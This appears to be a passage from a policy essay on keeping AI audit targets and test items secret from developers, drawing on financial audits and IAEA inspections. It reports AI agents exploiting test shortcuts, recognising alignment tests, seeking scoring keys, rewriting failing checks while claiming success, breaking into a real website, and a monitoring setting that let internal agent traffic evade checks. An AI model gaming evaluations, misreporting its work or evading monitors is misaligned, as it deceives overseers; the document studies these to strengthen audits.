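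AI auditors work mostly under contracts, and will increasingly work under statutes. They cannot use force to gain access if a developer refuses, and a developer who dislikes an auditor can often hire another. The contract therefore has to specify what happens after the auditor names a target. It might give the developer two hours to open the system, and require the auditor to report any longer delay in the published findings, with the developer's explanation. A developer might still refuse, but the refusal would be public.

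Developers also have legitimate secrets. Tucker accepts that negotiated inspections must balance short notice against the host's need to protect business information unrelated to the inspection. The auditor and the developer can agree in advance which material the developer may cover up, such as customers' names, so that negotiating this doesn't delay the inspection.

### Surprise in financial audits

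Financial auditors already combine public rules with secret targets under ordinary contracts. The American auditing standard AS 2301 and the international standard ISA 240 both require them to make some procedures unpredictable. AS 2301 suggests arriving unannounced, changing the time of year, testing amounts too small to attract attention, or visiting different branches from year to year. ISA 240 explains that people who know an auditor's usual procedures may find it easier to hide fraud.

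Clients can read both standards, so they know the auditor will do something unexpected, but not what it will be. The requirement is modest because neither standard specifies how much surprise is enough. An auditor could comply by adding one unusual test to a routine the client has known for years.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that wrote AS 2301, also inspects the audit firms. Each year it selects some of a firm's recent audits and checks how well the firm did them. It doesn't tell the firm which audits it selected until shortly before the inspection, because the firm could otherwise tidy up just those files.

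KPMG, one of the four largest firms, did that. It had performed badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. Sweet brought confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG soon afterwards. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked the 2016 and 2017 lists to her. In 2016 KPMG staff went back over audits on the list and improved the paperwork before the inspectors saw it. The scheme ended in early 2017, after someone at KPMG reported it.

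In January 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, charged six people. In March 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. The judge later sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating by its staff in internal training exams. US appeals courts have since taken a narrower view of when confidential regulatory information counts as property, which makes the wire fraud convictions a weaker precedent.

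The usual remedy for staff who leave to join a company they inspected is a cooling-off period. That might have stopped Sweet and Holder from moving straight to KPMG, but Wada leaked while he was still at the regulator. An AI auditor should therefore also require staff to report any job talks with a developer, and should take those who do off target planning the same day. When somebody who has seen the target list leaves, the auditor should draw a new one. This takes almost no work if the targets are random, and even less if the auditor draws them only a day or two before the visit.

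A former inspector still knows how colleagues think, even after they draw up a new list. Phillips repeats a story that the Iraqi official in charge of nuclear safeguards boasted of having deceived the IAEA with knowledge from his old job as an IAEA inspector. The story is second-hand, but the same risk exists wherever auditors and developers hire from the same small group of specialists. A former colleague may well guess which systems an auditor would find suspicious, but can't predict which ones a random draw will select.

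### What random selection can find

Suppose a developer's work falls into 20 areas, and one of them has a violation that persists from year to year. In each round, the auditor picks four areas at random and always recognises a violation in an area it examines. It has a 20% chance of finding the violation in any one round and an 80% chance of missing it. Over five rounds, the chance of finding it at least once is

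1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the auditor always examines the same four areas and the developer knows which, the violation can stay in one of the other sixteen forever. The auditor does the same amount of work in both cases. The table shows how other arrangements compare.

| Arrangement over five rounds | Chance of finding the violation |
|---|---|
| Four random areas each round | 67% |
| The same four known areas, with the violation elsewhere | 0% |
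| Four random areas, but the list leaks half the time and the developer cleans up | 41% |
| Four random areas, but the auditor notices only 60% of violations it could see | 47% |
| Two announced areas every round and two random ones from the other 18, where the violation is | 45% |
| Four areas not yet examined each round, with a violation that stays put | 100% |

The method in the last row is faster than random selection with repeats, but it becomes predictable. After four rounds, the developer knows which four areas the auditor will examine in the fifth. It also knows that the auditor won't return to an area it has already examined, so it can move risky work there. Random selection with repeats avoids this problem because the auditor may return to any area. As a compromise, an auditor could give areas it hasn't examined recently a higher chance of selection while keeping some chance of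 selecting the others.

In the row with two announced areas, the auditor follows Lazear's argument for announcing targets in those areas and keeps the other targets secret. This gives the auditor dependable compliance in the two areas that matter most, but the auditor finds a violation elsewhere less often. The arrangement is worthwhile if those two areas carry most of the danger.

All of these figures depend on the list of 20 areas being complete, because no selection method will find a violation in an unlisted area.

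### What to tell an AI developer in advance

The auditor can publish in full any *criteria* that state the property itself. It should define the terms precisely enough that the developer and the auditor would classify the same case the same way.

The auditor can also publish the *scope*, which is the complete list of areas it may choose from and the rule for choosing. A long list reveals little about which areas will be chosen and encourages the developer to keep all of them in order. But asking for large amounts of data from every area would be a mistake. UNMOVIC regretted its "vacuum cleaner" approach, which burdened both sides with information that nobody used. Developers can preserve records from all 20 areas fairly cheaply, and the auditor need only collect them from the four it selects.

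*Dates* need more care because the developer has to know when to provide accounts, a secure room and people to interview. The auditor can announce a period for that work but should keep the dates of its random checks secret. This is easier for evaluators who work inside a company, because they are there every day and their arrival doesn't reveal a check. Checks on past records are easier still, because the auditor can draw its sample once the period is over.

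An auditor often can't hide which models it will test. If a developer is about to release one new model, it knows that the auditor will test that model before release, and roughly when. The auditor can still withhold the test items and the exact time of testing. It can also reserve the right to examine any model in internal use, including unfinished versions, so that the developer doesn't know which version it will test.

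Some targets can be public because the developer can't easily hide them. METR announced its focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI could hardly hide, and the staff behind it now know that outsiders are watching. But staff on smaller runs also know that their work is less likely to attract attention, so METR would benefit from spending a few days on some of those runs, chosen at random.

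A legal requirement makes the timing of audits more predictable. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. A developer will know years ahead that an audit is due, and it will also know the month if the auditor comes at the same time each year. It could fix its monitoring in the weeks before the visit, or put off a risky training run until the auditor has gone.

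An annual audit can be spread over several visits. An auditor with the capacity to examine four areas a year could examine one each quarter, on undisclosed dates. The chance of detecting a persistent violation over the year is still 20%, as long as the four areas are different, and the developer can no longer count on a season without an audit. The audit should also cover the whole year's records, rather than the company's state on the day of the visit.

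But one round a year is very slow. Five annual rounds starting in 2028 would run until 2032, and a violation in one of 20 areas would still have a one-in-three chance of being missed every time. Developers release new models far more often than that. To have about the same 67% chance of catching the violation within a single year, the auditor would have to examine 13 or 14 of the 20 areas. If it can't examine that many, it should tell whoever relies on the audit how little of the company it has seen.

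## During the audit: keeping tests from the developer who runs the model

An auditor that has kept its targets secret must still send its questions to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers. This gives the developer several chances to log, read or reuse each question.

### The path of one test item

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an unreleased model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. One of its test items describes a failed laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong. A separate answer key lists what a correct answer must contain. The item then takes this route:

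1. The auditor's test program adds instructions to the question and sends it over an encrypted connection. Outsiders can't read it on the way. If the program comes from the developer, though, the developer's software handles the question before encrypting it.
2. The encryption ends at the developer's servers, which may save the text in a log for billing or troubleshooting. Backup systems may then copy the log.
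3. A safety filter may read the question and forward it to a human reviewer. Such filters look for questions about growing viruses, so the auditor's most sensitive items are the likeliest to attract attention.
4. The model processes the question in the server's memory. The server may keep some of this work for a while to answer similar requests faster.
5. The model's answer, with any written reasoning, passes back through the same logs. A good answer gives the developer a worked solution, even if it never sees the key.
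6. The auditor compares the answer with the key. If a person or a local program does this, the key stays private. Many evaluators use a language model as the grader, and if the same developer hosts the grader, the auditor sends it the key as well.
7. Weeks or months later, the developer's staff may copy the stored conversations into a collection that they use to find faults or train the next model.

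Tests in which the model acts as an agent expose more to the developer than other tests do. Each file the model opens goes to the developer's servers as part of the next message, so after forty steps the developer may hold most of the test environment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. This is reasonable, since a poor setup can make a model look weaker than it is, but the auditor should first check which records the software keeps.

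A held-out test set becomes less secret once the auditor runs it on the developer's servers, as with ARC Prize's semi-private tasks. The biosecurity evaluator SecureBio keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares models' results on these tasks with their results on its other tasks. If the developer stores the prompts, that comparison gets weaker each time SecureBio runs the tasks. An auditor with 200 fresh items could use 50 in each of four audits, but the results would be less precise. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 items and 7 with 50.

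### Promises, logs and separate teams

The easiest safeguard to set up is a contract in which the developer promises not to view, retain or train on the test material, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The auditor should ask for all three promises, because a developer that only promises not to train on the material can still read it and learn what its next model will have to do. The contract should also cover the model's answers and anything the developer's staff derive from the material, such as reworded questions.

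SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. It also withholds the solutions to its private tasks and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't tell which tasks to work on. But a developer that keeps the logs has the questions and its model's answers, and could pay its own experts to grade them, which would make withholding the individual task scores much less useful.

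A promise from the developer takes little more than lawyers' time to arrange, and it gives honest staff a clear rule. But if someone broke it, the auditor would probably never find out.

*Restricted logging* leaves the developer with less material to misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that OpenAI won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Auditors of unreleased models can't count on the same terms. In survey answers published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it offered outside evaluators zero retention on request, but that this was not always technically possible before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep the records. Neither company chose the survey option for keeping no logs.

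Developers have a reason to want logs, because an auditor may have access to a version of the model without safeguards. If someone steals the auditor's password, the logs may be the only way to see what the thief did. OpenAI also points out that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, and it is previewing a system that it says can detect these while keeping zero retention. Another option is for the developer to keep an encrypted log that it can open only with a key held by the auditor. Staff could then investigate a suspected theft after asking the auditor for the key.

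Deleting the logs has a drawback for the auditor too, because there is no second record if the two sides later disagree about what the model answered. It can also conflict with record-keeping rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The contract should specify that those records contain the audit's results but not its test items.

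Even if the developer keeps no log, its safety filter still processes the questions, and the developer can still see the pattern of traffic. Three hundred long requests from a biosecurity group two weeks before a release would reveal the audit's subject and approximate size. The auditor also has to trust that the developer deleted the data.

*Separate teams* inside the developer can keep the test material from the people most able to exploit it. A few named employees support the audit, the company's systems block everyone else from the material, and a log records who opens it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes similar controls, such as limiting access to people who need it and ending it on a fixed date. The paper, which Google supported, grew out of workshops on how evaluators might leak or steal a developer's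 secrets, but the same controls would also protect an evaluator's tests from the developer.

The separation makes the audit slower, because the support staff can't just ask a colleague on the training team to fix a fault in the model's server. A small company may not have enough people to separate the teams. Senior managers often supervise both teams, and employees who change jobs take what they remember with them. The restrictions also have to apply to the developer's internal AI agents, which may be able to search files that no human on the training team would open.

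A *canary string*, one form of the canary data that Brundage and colleagues suggest, is a random sequence of characters placed in the test files. An honest developer can search its training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. The auditor can also check whether a later model has memorized the string, for example by comparing the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random strings. A model that wasn't trained on the real string would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking it first.

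Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but a dishonest developer can delete them with a single command, and a model may train on a file without memorising the string. A well-known canary in the prompt could also help the model detect that it is being tested. An invented detail, such as the name of a laboratory that doesn't exist, is less obvious. The auditor can put one such detail in the items it sends to the model and a different one in those it gives to the grader. If a later model reproduces one of them, the auditor can tell which route the test items probably leaked through.

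### Moving the test off the developer's servers

The auditor can keep its questions completely private by running the model on its own hardware. This is easy when anyone can download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Otherwise, the developer has to give the auditor the weights. Anyone who stole them would have the model, so Hurel and colleagues treat model theft as a major security risk. NIST runs its voluntary tests on its own infrastructure and data, but a developer is unlikely to send a small nonprofit its best unreleased model.

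European law may go further. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU rule would give the European Commission access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, as well as every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. Private auditors would not automatically have this regulatory power.

Running the model elsewhere creates other problems. The auditor's copy may lack the real product's filters and tools, and the auditor has to check that it is the same version. The auditor can also misconfigure the test environment. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which such an error gave models access to the public internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. An internet connection can also let a model send test material outside the test environment.

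A *secure enclave* lets the developer and the auditor run a test without showing each other the model or the questions. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The two sides first agree on a program to run the test. The chip loads the program and signs a digital fingerprint of it, which each side checks. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions, along with keys that only that program can use. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as transcripts to the auditor and a total score to the developer.

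OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, demonstrated this kind of mutual privacy with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The aim was to hide the institute's questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's model from the institute. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't establish that the method would work for a full audit of a leading model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think these tools will probably have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run. They note that the enclaves described in 2024 needed everyone to be online at the same time. An auditor also can't easily change a test halfway through, because both sides would have to approve the new program. This is a serious drawback because the most useful question is often one nobody thought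 of beforehand.

Enclaves can also leak the questions. The agreed program may contain a bug, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly protected chips, sometimes by tampering with the machine. A developer that owns the machine has plenty of opportunity to do this. Even so, an enclave would make cheating far harder than a contract does, and the developer wouldn't have to hand over its model. For now, most auditors will have to combine a contract, restricted logging and a small number of fresh items, and accept that a determined developer could defeat all three.

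### The dispute over FrontierMath

Vague terms can cause a lot of trouble even without evidence of cheating, as a dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows. The research organisation Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, a set of very hard unpublished problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known.

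In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around when o3 was announced. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

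Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But outsiders could not confirm that it hadn't, because the promise was verbal and Epoch had not yet tested the model independently. OpenAI could also have benefited without training on them, by trying several versions of a model in private and announcing the best result, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

Epoch later published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50. This was weaker protection than a true held-out set because OpenAI would still receive the questions, but OpenAI couldn't train a model on Epoch's answers to those 50 problems.

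In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December score had ordinary explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better setup, the two tests covered different selections of problems, and the released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested. Some readers took the gap as a sign of cheating. Clear terms about access would have removed that suspicion, though they wouldn't have explained the gap.

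### What the published terms cover

Epoch's case raises four questions that an agreement should settle: who owns the test items, who may see them, what those people may do with the items, and what the public may know about the arrangement. The main published terms cover these questions very unevenly.

AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations, written by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that includes SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' practices rather than binding rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute explains.

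| Terms | What the auditor gets | Protection for the auditor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Sufficient access, and control over methods, analysis and the report | The auditor may withhold hazardous or proprietary material; SecureBio adds its ban on training separately |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts | A right to use its work for research, with OpenAI's approval before publication | No promise about viewing, retention or training |
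| OpenAI's playbook | Advice on getting the best performance from the model, and reasoning records where needed | A preference for private or new tasks, but no limits on what the developer does with them |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | The minimum information necessary | None; the duties of confidentiality fall on the auditor |
| EU code | "Appropriate" access, information and time | No training on test runs without permission, in the rules on access after release |

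The EU code offers the clearest protection of the five. Under its rules on access after release, signatories agree to use outside evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks. They also agree not to train on test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission, though they may still look at this material for safety purposes. The code is much vaguer about how much access evaluators should get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that it doesn't define which access is appropriate for a given evaluation, and they propose three levels, from questioning the model to full access to its weights and internal activity.

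The terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts mainly protect OpenAI. Its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. An auditor who writes a new test item in response to something the model did may therefore need OpenAI's permission to describe that item elsewhere. Material the auditor can show it already had is exempt, so the auditor should make dated copies of its test items before the first session. The contract should also specify who owns any items written during the audit.

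The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, although OpenAI chose to publish these parts. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether an auditor negotiated better protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, had to judge evaluators' access and independence from other signs because the contracts were not public. Auditors could partly fix this by publishing the clauses about their tests, which would not reveal the tests.

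A useful clause would name the employees who may see test items and let them use the items only to fix technical faults. It would ban training on the items, the answers and anything derived from them, and set a date for deletion. It would also apply to the cloud company that owns the servers and to anyone else who handles the data for the developer. It would require the developer to report any breach and let the auditor inspect the log of who opened the test material. Without access to that log, the auditor can't check whether the developer has kept any of its other promises.

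### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host in September 2026, can check much more than an outsider can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the traffic of internal agents, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider sending secret test questions would probably not have found it.

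Working inside the company doesn't guarantee auditors full access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to analyze themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

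Embedded evaluators also expose more of their methods to the developer. To protect the developer's secrets, Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions such as company-managed devices, supervision, activity logs, and checks on material before it leaves the building. These precautions are reasonable, and banks and nuclear plants use similar ones. But a log of an evaluator's searches also shows which records they thought suspicious, what words they searched for and when they lost interest. A supervisor who sits in on interviews learns the questions, and perhaps the source of a tip.

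The auditor can keep some of this private by planning on paper, as it does with its targets, and by requesting a whole month of agent logs instead of the three days it cares about. The developer can give the record of the evaluators' activity to a security team that doesn't work on the audited systems and may open the record only if it suspects a leak. Confidential interviews need a room without a supervisor and a booking method that managers can't see. These measures take extra time, and a request for a month of logs may worry a developer with trade secrets to protect.

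This exposure matters less for records the auditor has already copied, but the developer can still use what it learns to change what goes into future logs. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. The longer an evaluator stays, the more chances the developer has to learn that evaluator's habits. Random sampling and staff changes help, although a new evaluator needs weeks to learn the systems the last one already knew.

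Embedded evaluators can also protect the secret tests of their colleagues outside. With the right access, they could search the training data for canary strings, check that a log was deleted, and see whether anyone on the training team had opened the auditor's files. The contract could explicitly assign them these checks, so that outside auditors don't have to rely only on the developer's promises.

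### Keeping the scoring from the model

METR reported in August 2026 that agents under test had tried to learn how the evaluation scored them, so an auditor has to keep its scoring method secret from the model as well as from the developer. A model may look for the scoring method even if its developer is honest.

Even a model that never finds the key can exploit the scoring. OpenAI's playbook gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The raw results put GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts that exploited the test, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

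The playbook also gives an example of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment test in 52% of these runs and in none of the comparison runs. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

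The auditor should run its scoring program on a machine the model can't reach, and keep the answer key off any computer the model can search. It should also erase the model's files between runs, or one agent may leave notes for the next. The task instructions must still state everything a correct solution needs. If the auditor hides a requirement to keep its scoring secret, an honest model may fail the test, and the developer will be right to contest the result.

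## After the audit: what evidence to show the developer

An auditor has to give the developer enough evidence to fix the fault, and to challenge the finding if it is wrong. The auditor seldom has to disclose everything used in the audit to do this. Suppose an auditor gives a coding agent 60 programming tasks in which the code keeps failing an automatic check. In 15 of them, the agent rewrites the check so that the code passes, then reports that it fixed the code. The table lists what the auditor could disclose, from least to most revealing.

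| What the auditor discloses | What the developer can repair | What it can contest | What it learns about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion alone: the agent sometimes misreports its work | Very little, until its staff find the fault themselves | Almost nothing | That the auditor tested honesty and found something |
| The type of failure: the agent rewrites failing checks and claims success | Any version that its staff can reproduce with their own tests | Whether this behaviour breaks a rule | Which situation the auditor tests |
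| Selected examples: three of the 15 failures | The same, with less searching | Whether the auditor misread those three | What the auditor's scenarios look like |
| Full transcripts of all 60 jobs | Rarer versions of the fault | The failure rate and each scoring decision | Every item used, and any failure the auditor overlooked |
| The procedure: how the auditor built, ran and scored the jobs | The same fault in later models, by repeating the test during development | Whether the set-up caused the result | How to rehearse for the next audit |
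| The indicators and the whole test set, including unused items | Anything the test can find | Everything, by repeating the audit | Exactly what will pass |

Disclosing the type of failure usually helps the developer most with repairs. Once the developer's staff know that the agent tampers with checks, they can write a hundred tasks of their own to test for it. Further transcripts save them time, but each one reveals a test item that the auditor can't reuse.

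A developer may need quite different evidence to contest a finding. In the sandbagging case, the developer's best reply was that harmless models show the same jump in score. To support that reply, the developer needs the procedure and its false alarm rate, but no transcripts. The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide. An auditor can disclose a procedure that is already public while withholding every transcript.

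Developers will find it harder to contest scoring mistakes if they can't see the transcripts. ISED warns that a language model used to count refusals may misclassify answers systematically, and recommends that people check some of the model's decisions. An auditor who wants to withhold the transcripts can have a person check a random sample of the scored answers, then tell the developer how many were scored wrongly.

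The auditor can also write new examples solely to share with the developer. ISED suggests sharing synthetic examples when a dataset is too dangerous to release, and the same approach protects a test set. If the agent fails a quarter of the time, running it on about a dozen new jobs should produce three failures. The developer can study those real failures while the original 60 jobs stay private.

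### Ask for the developer's account first

The auditor should usually ask for the developer's own account before showing it any evidence. UN inspectors had good reason to do this in Iraq, which had to declare all its weapons programmes. Tucker describes a pattern of "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote its declarations to hide whatever they hadn't detected. When they produced proof of something missing, Iraq made another partial admission and claimed its disclosure was now complete. Its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, so the inspectors learned little from them.

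Even a false declaration could help the inspectors, because they could check it for gaps. Iraq declared early on that only ten scientists had worked on its biological warfare programme. The inspectors noticed that the declaration included senior officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding names. They eventually determined that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

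Iraq's explanations also gave the inspectors facts to check. Western suppliers told them that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988. Hospitals use growth media to culture samples from patients, but a weapons program can use it to grow bacteria. The inspectors could account for only 22 tons. When they confronted Iraq with the gap, it said that it had sent the other 17 tons to four regional clinics and that all four had burned down in riots.

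The story failed on three points. Iraq's hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports didn't include the types that hospitals use most, and they had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less because an opened pack soon spoils. Tucker cites a UN report of April 1995 for the packaging. Anyone who sees the suppliers' records before having to explain the missing tons can invent a better story.

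Suppose an AI auditor finds a log showing that a developer's monitoring was off on 9 March. If the auditor asks whether monitoring was off that day, the developer only has to confirm what the auditor already knows. Asking for a list of every outage since January may reveal others. If the list leaves out 9 March, the auditor learns that the developer either keeps poor records or doesn't report everything in them.

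An omission is weaker evidence against a developer than it was against Iraq, because a safety team may never have heard about the outage. The auditor should ask which records the staff searched and who answered. It should also announce at the start of every audit that it will ask for the developer's account before showing evidence, so that the request isn't a trap. A few days is enough for most answers.

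### Evidence the developer can't change

Showing evidence is safer when the other side can no longer alter it. In its first declaration of nuclear material to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea stated that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left from extracting it. By July the results had begun to contradict the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

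Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match, because the mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. These samples didn't match each other, and the plutonium didn't fit the fuel's declared history either. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to two gloves from different pairs. In his briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), he said there should be undeclared plutonium to match the waste and undeclared waste to match the plutonium. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium was grams or kilograms.

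At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, the IAEA explained its concerns in detail to North Korea's minister of atomic energy. In February 1993 it formally requested access to two sites and included a list of the main inconsistencies. The discussions were worthwhile because errors in declarations are common and, as Blix noted, talks had already resolved some minor ones. Sharing the details also did little harm to the evidence from the samples, since North Korea could no longer change them and any new explanation had to fit them. An AI auditor that holds its own copy of a developer's logs can be similarly open about a contradiction in them.

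A developer that sees some of the evidence might hide what the auditor hasn't yet collected. In the autumn of 1992, after the IAEA had begun questioning North Korea, satellite pictures showed that what looked like a waste store was being covered with earth. The road to it disappeared, and trees and shrubs were planted. North Korea may have been reacting to the questions, but it would have had reason to hide an undeclared site anyway. An AI auditor should copy all the related records before it mentions the first contradiction.

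Some evidence is also harder to hide than the offence itself. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Similarly, an AI developer can delete a record of a secret training run more easily than it can hide the bill for the computing power. The auditor can disclose this kind of evidence at less risk, because knowing about it doesn't make it much easier to remove.

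The IAEA handled the satellite pictures, which came from a third party, differently from the samples. Two IAEA officials had visited a building in September and seen only one storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. In a closed session in February, IAEA staff showed the pictures to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states' representatives. A former IAEA official thought the pictures were enough to win the Board's support for an inspection, according to recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. The IAEA generally leaves some technical detail out of its reports and explains it to member states in restricted briefings.

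North Korea objected that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own sample analysis had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it couldn't ignore the information. This was a good answer, because the contradiction between the samples would have remained without the third party's pictures. An AI auditor can likewise use an employee's tip to decide where to look, then base its finding on a log that it is free to show the developer.

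The evidence didn't persuade North Korea to open the sites. On 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone into weapons. The Board didn't claim that North Korea had built a bomb, which the samples could not have shown.

### Evidence the auditor isn't free to share

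The IAEA had a much harder time with Iran, because the accusation came from documents that other countries had supplied. The documents appeared to describe a uranium project called Green Salt, tests of high explosives, and a redesign of the payload chamber of Iran's Shahab-3 missile. The IAEA called these the "alleged studies". Iran denied the allegations and said the documents were forged.

Part of the later quarrel between the IAEA and Iran started with the wording of their 2007 work plan. In the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA promises Iran "access to the documentation". In the next sentence, Iran agrees to give its assessment "upon receiving all related documents". If the IAEA only showed Iran a document on a screen, Iran could say it had received nothing. An AI auditor's contract should specify whether the developer will get copies or a supervised viewing.

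Iran did see electronic versions of the documents. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, explained that the IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. He thought releasing the less sensitive documents would clearly help the investigation. In another *Introductory Statement* to the Board, he called on the countries that had supplied the documents to let the IAEA share them.

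Common Dreams (2008) reports that one reason the United States refused was that Iranian security staff might have recognised the handwriting in notes on a letter and identified the writer. The claim comes from a single unnamed source, so it is weak evidence of the American government's reasons. But any auditor with a confidential source faces the same risk, and can often reduce it by retyping a document.

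In May 2008 Iran replied to the allegations with a 117-page presentation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2008) records that Iran confirmed some of the information and concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format. Iran said it needed copies of the documents to prove they were forged. Its envoy also complained that Iran had not received documents on time, according to *Soltanieh*, a report by the Iranian state news agency IRNA.

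The IAEA agreed with part of the complaint. It acknowledged in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) that being unable to provide copies or originals was making further progress difficult. But in June 2009 it judged that Iran had seen enough to respond on the substance.

Both of these statements can be true, because Iran's objections required different evidence. Iran needed to know only which explosives test the IAEA meant in order to show that the test had a civilian purpose, but to show that a document was forged, it needed the document, and preferably the original paper. The IAEA admitted that it had limited means of authenticating the documents.

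The letter with handwritten notes shows how much Iran could confirm without a copy of the disputed documents. Iran confirmed that the underlying letter existed and let the IAEA see the original, according to the IAEA's *Mise en œuvre de l'accord de garanties TNP* (2009), the French text of its August report. The IAEA saw this as a direct link between the documentation and Iran. It still complained that Iran answered many of its questions with partial replies or simple denials.

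The IAEA also asked Iran to go through the documentation and specify what was correct and what was fabricated. AI auditors could ask a developer to do the same for each fact in a draft finding. This would make it harder for the developer to discredit a whole report by attacking one badly labelled transcript.

AI auditors may also receive material with conditions attached, such as a government's classified test questions or a method another company found for bypassing a safeguard. Before using it, they should ask the supplier what they may show the developer. If they can't show any of it, they can still use it to decide where to look, but they shouldn't block a release on that material alone.

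Sometimes the accused party turns down evidence. The European Union (2009) noted that the IAEA had been offering Syria all of its satellite imagery since May 2008, including pictures from other countries, and that Syria had so far declined. The pictures were part of an inquiry into a destroyed site at Dair Alzour. A developer that refuses a supervised viewing has a weaker case for complaining that the auditor withheld evidence, though it may have genuine legal reasons for refusing.

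### How much fairness requires

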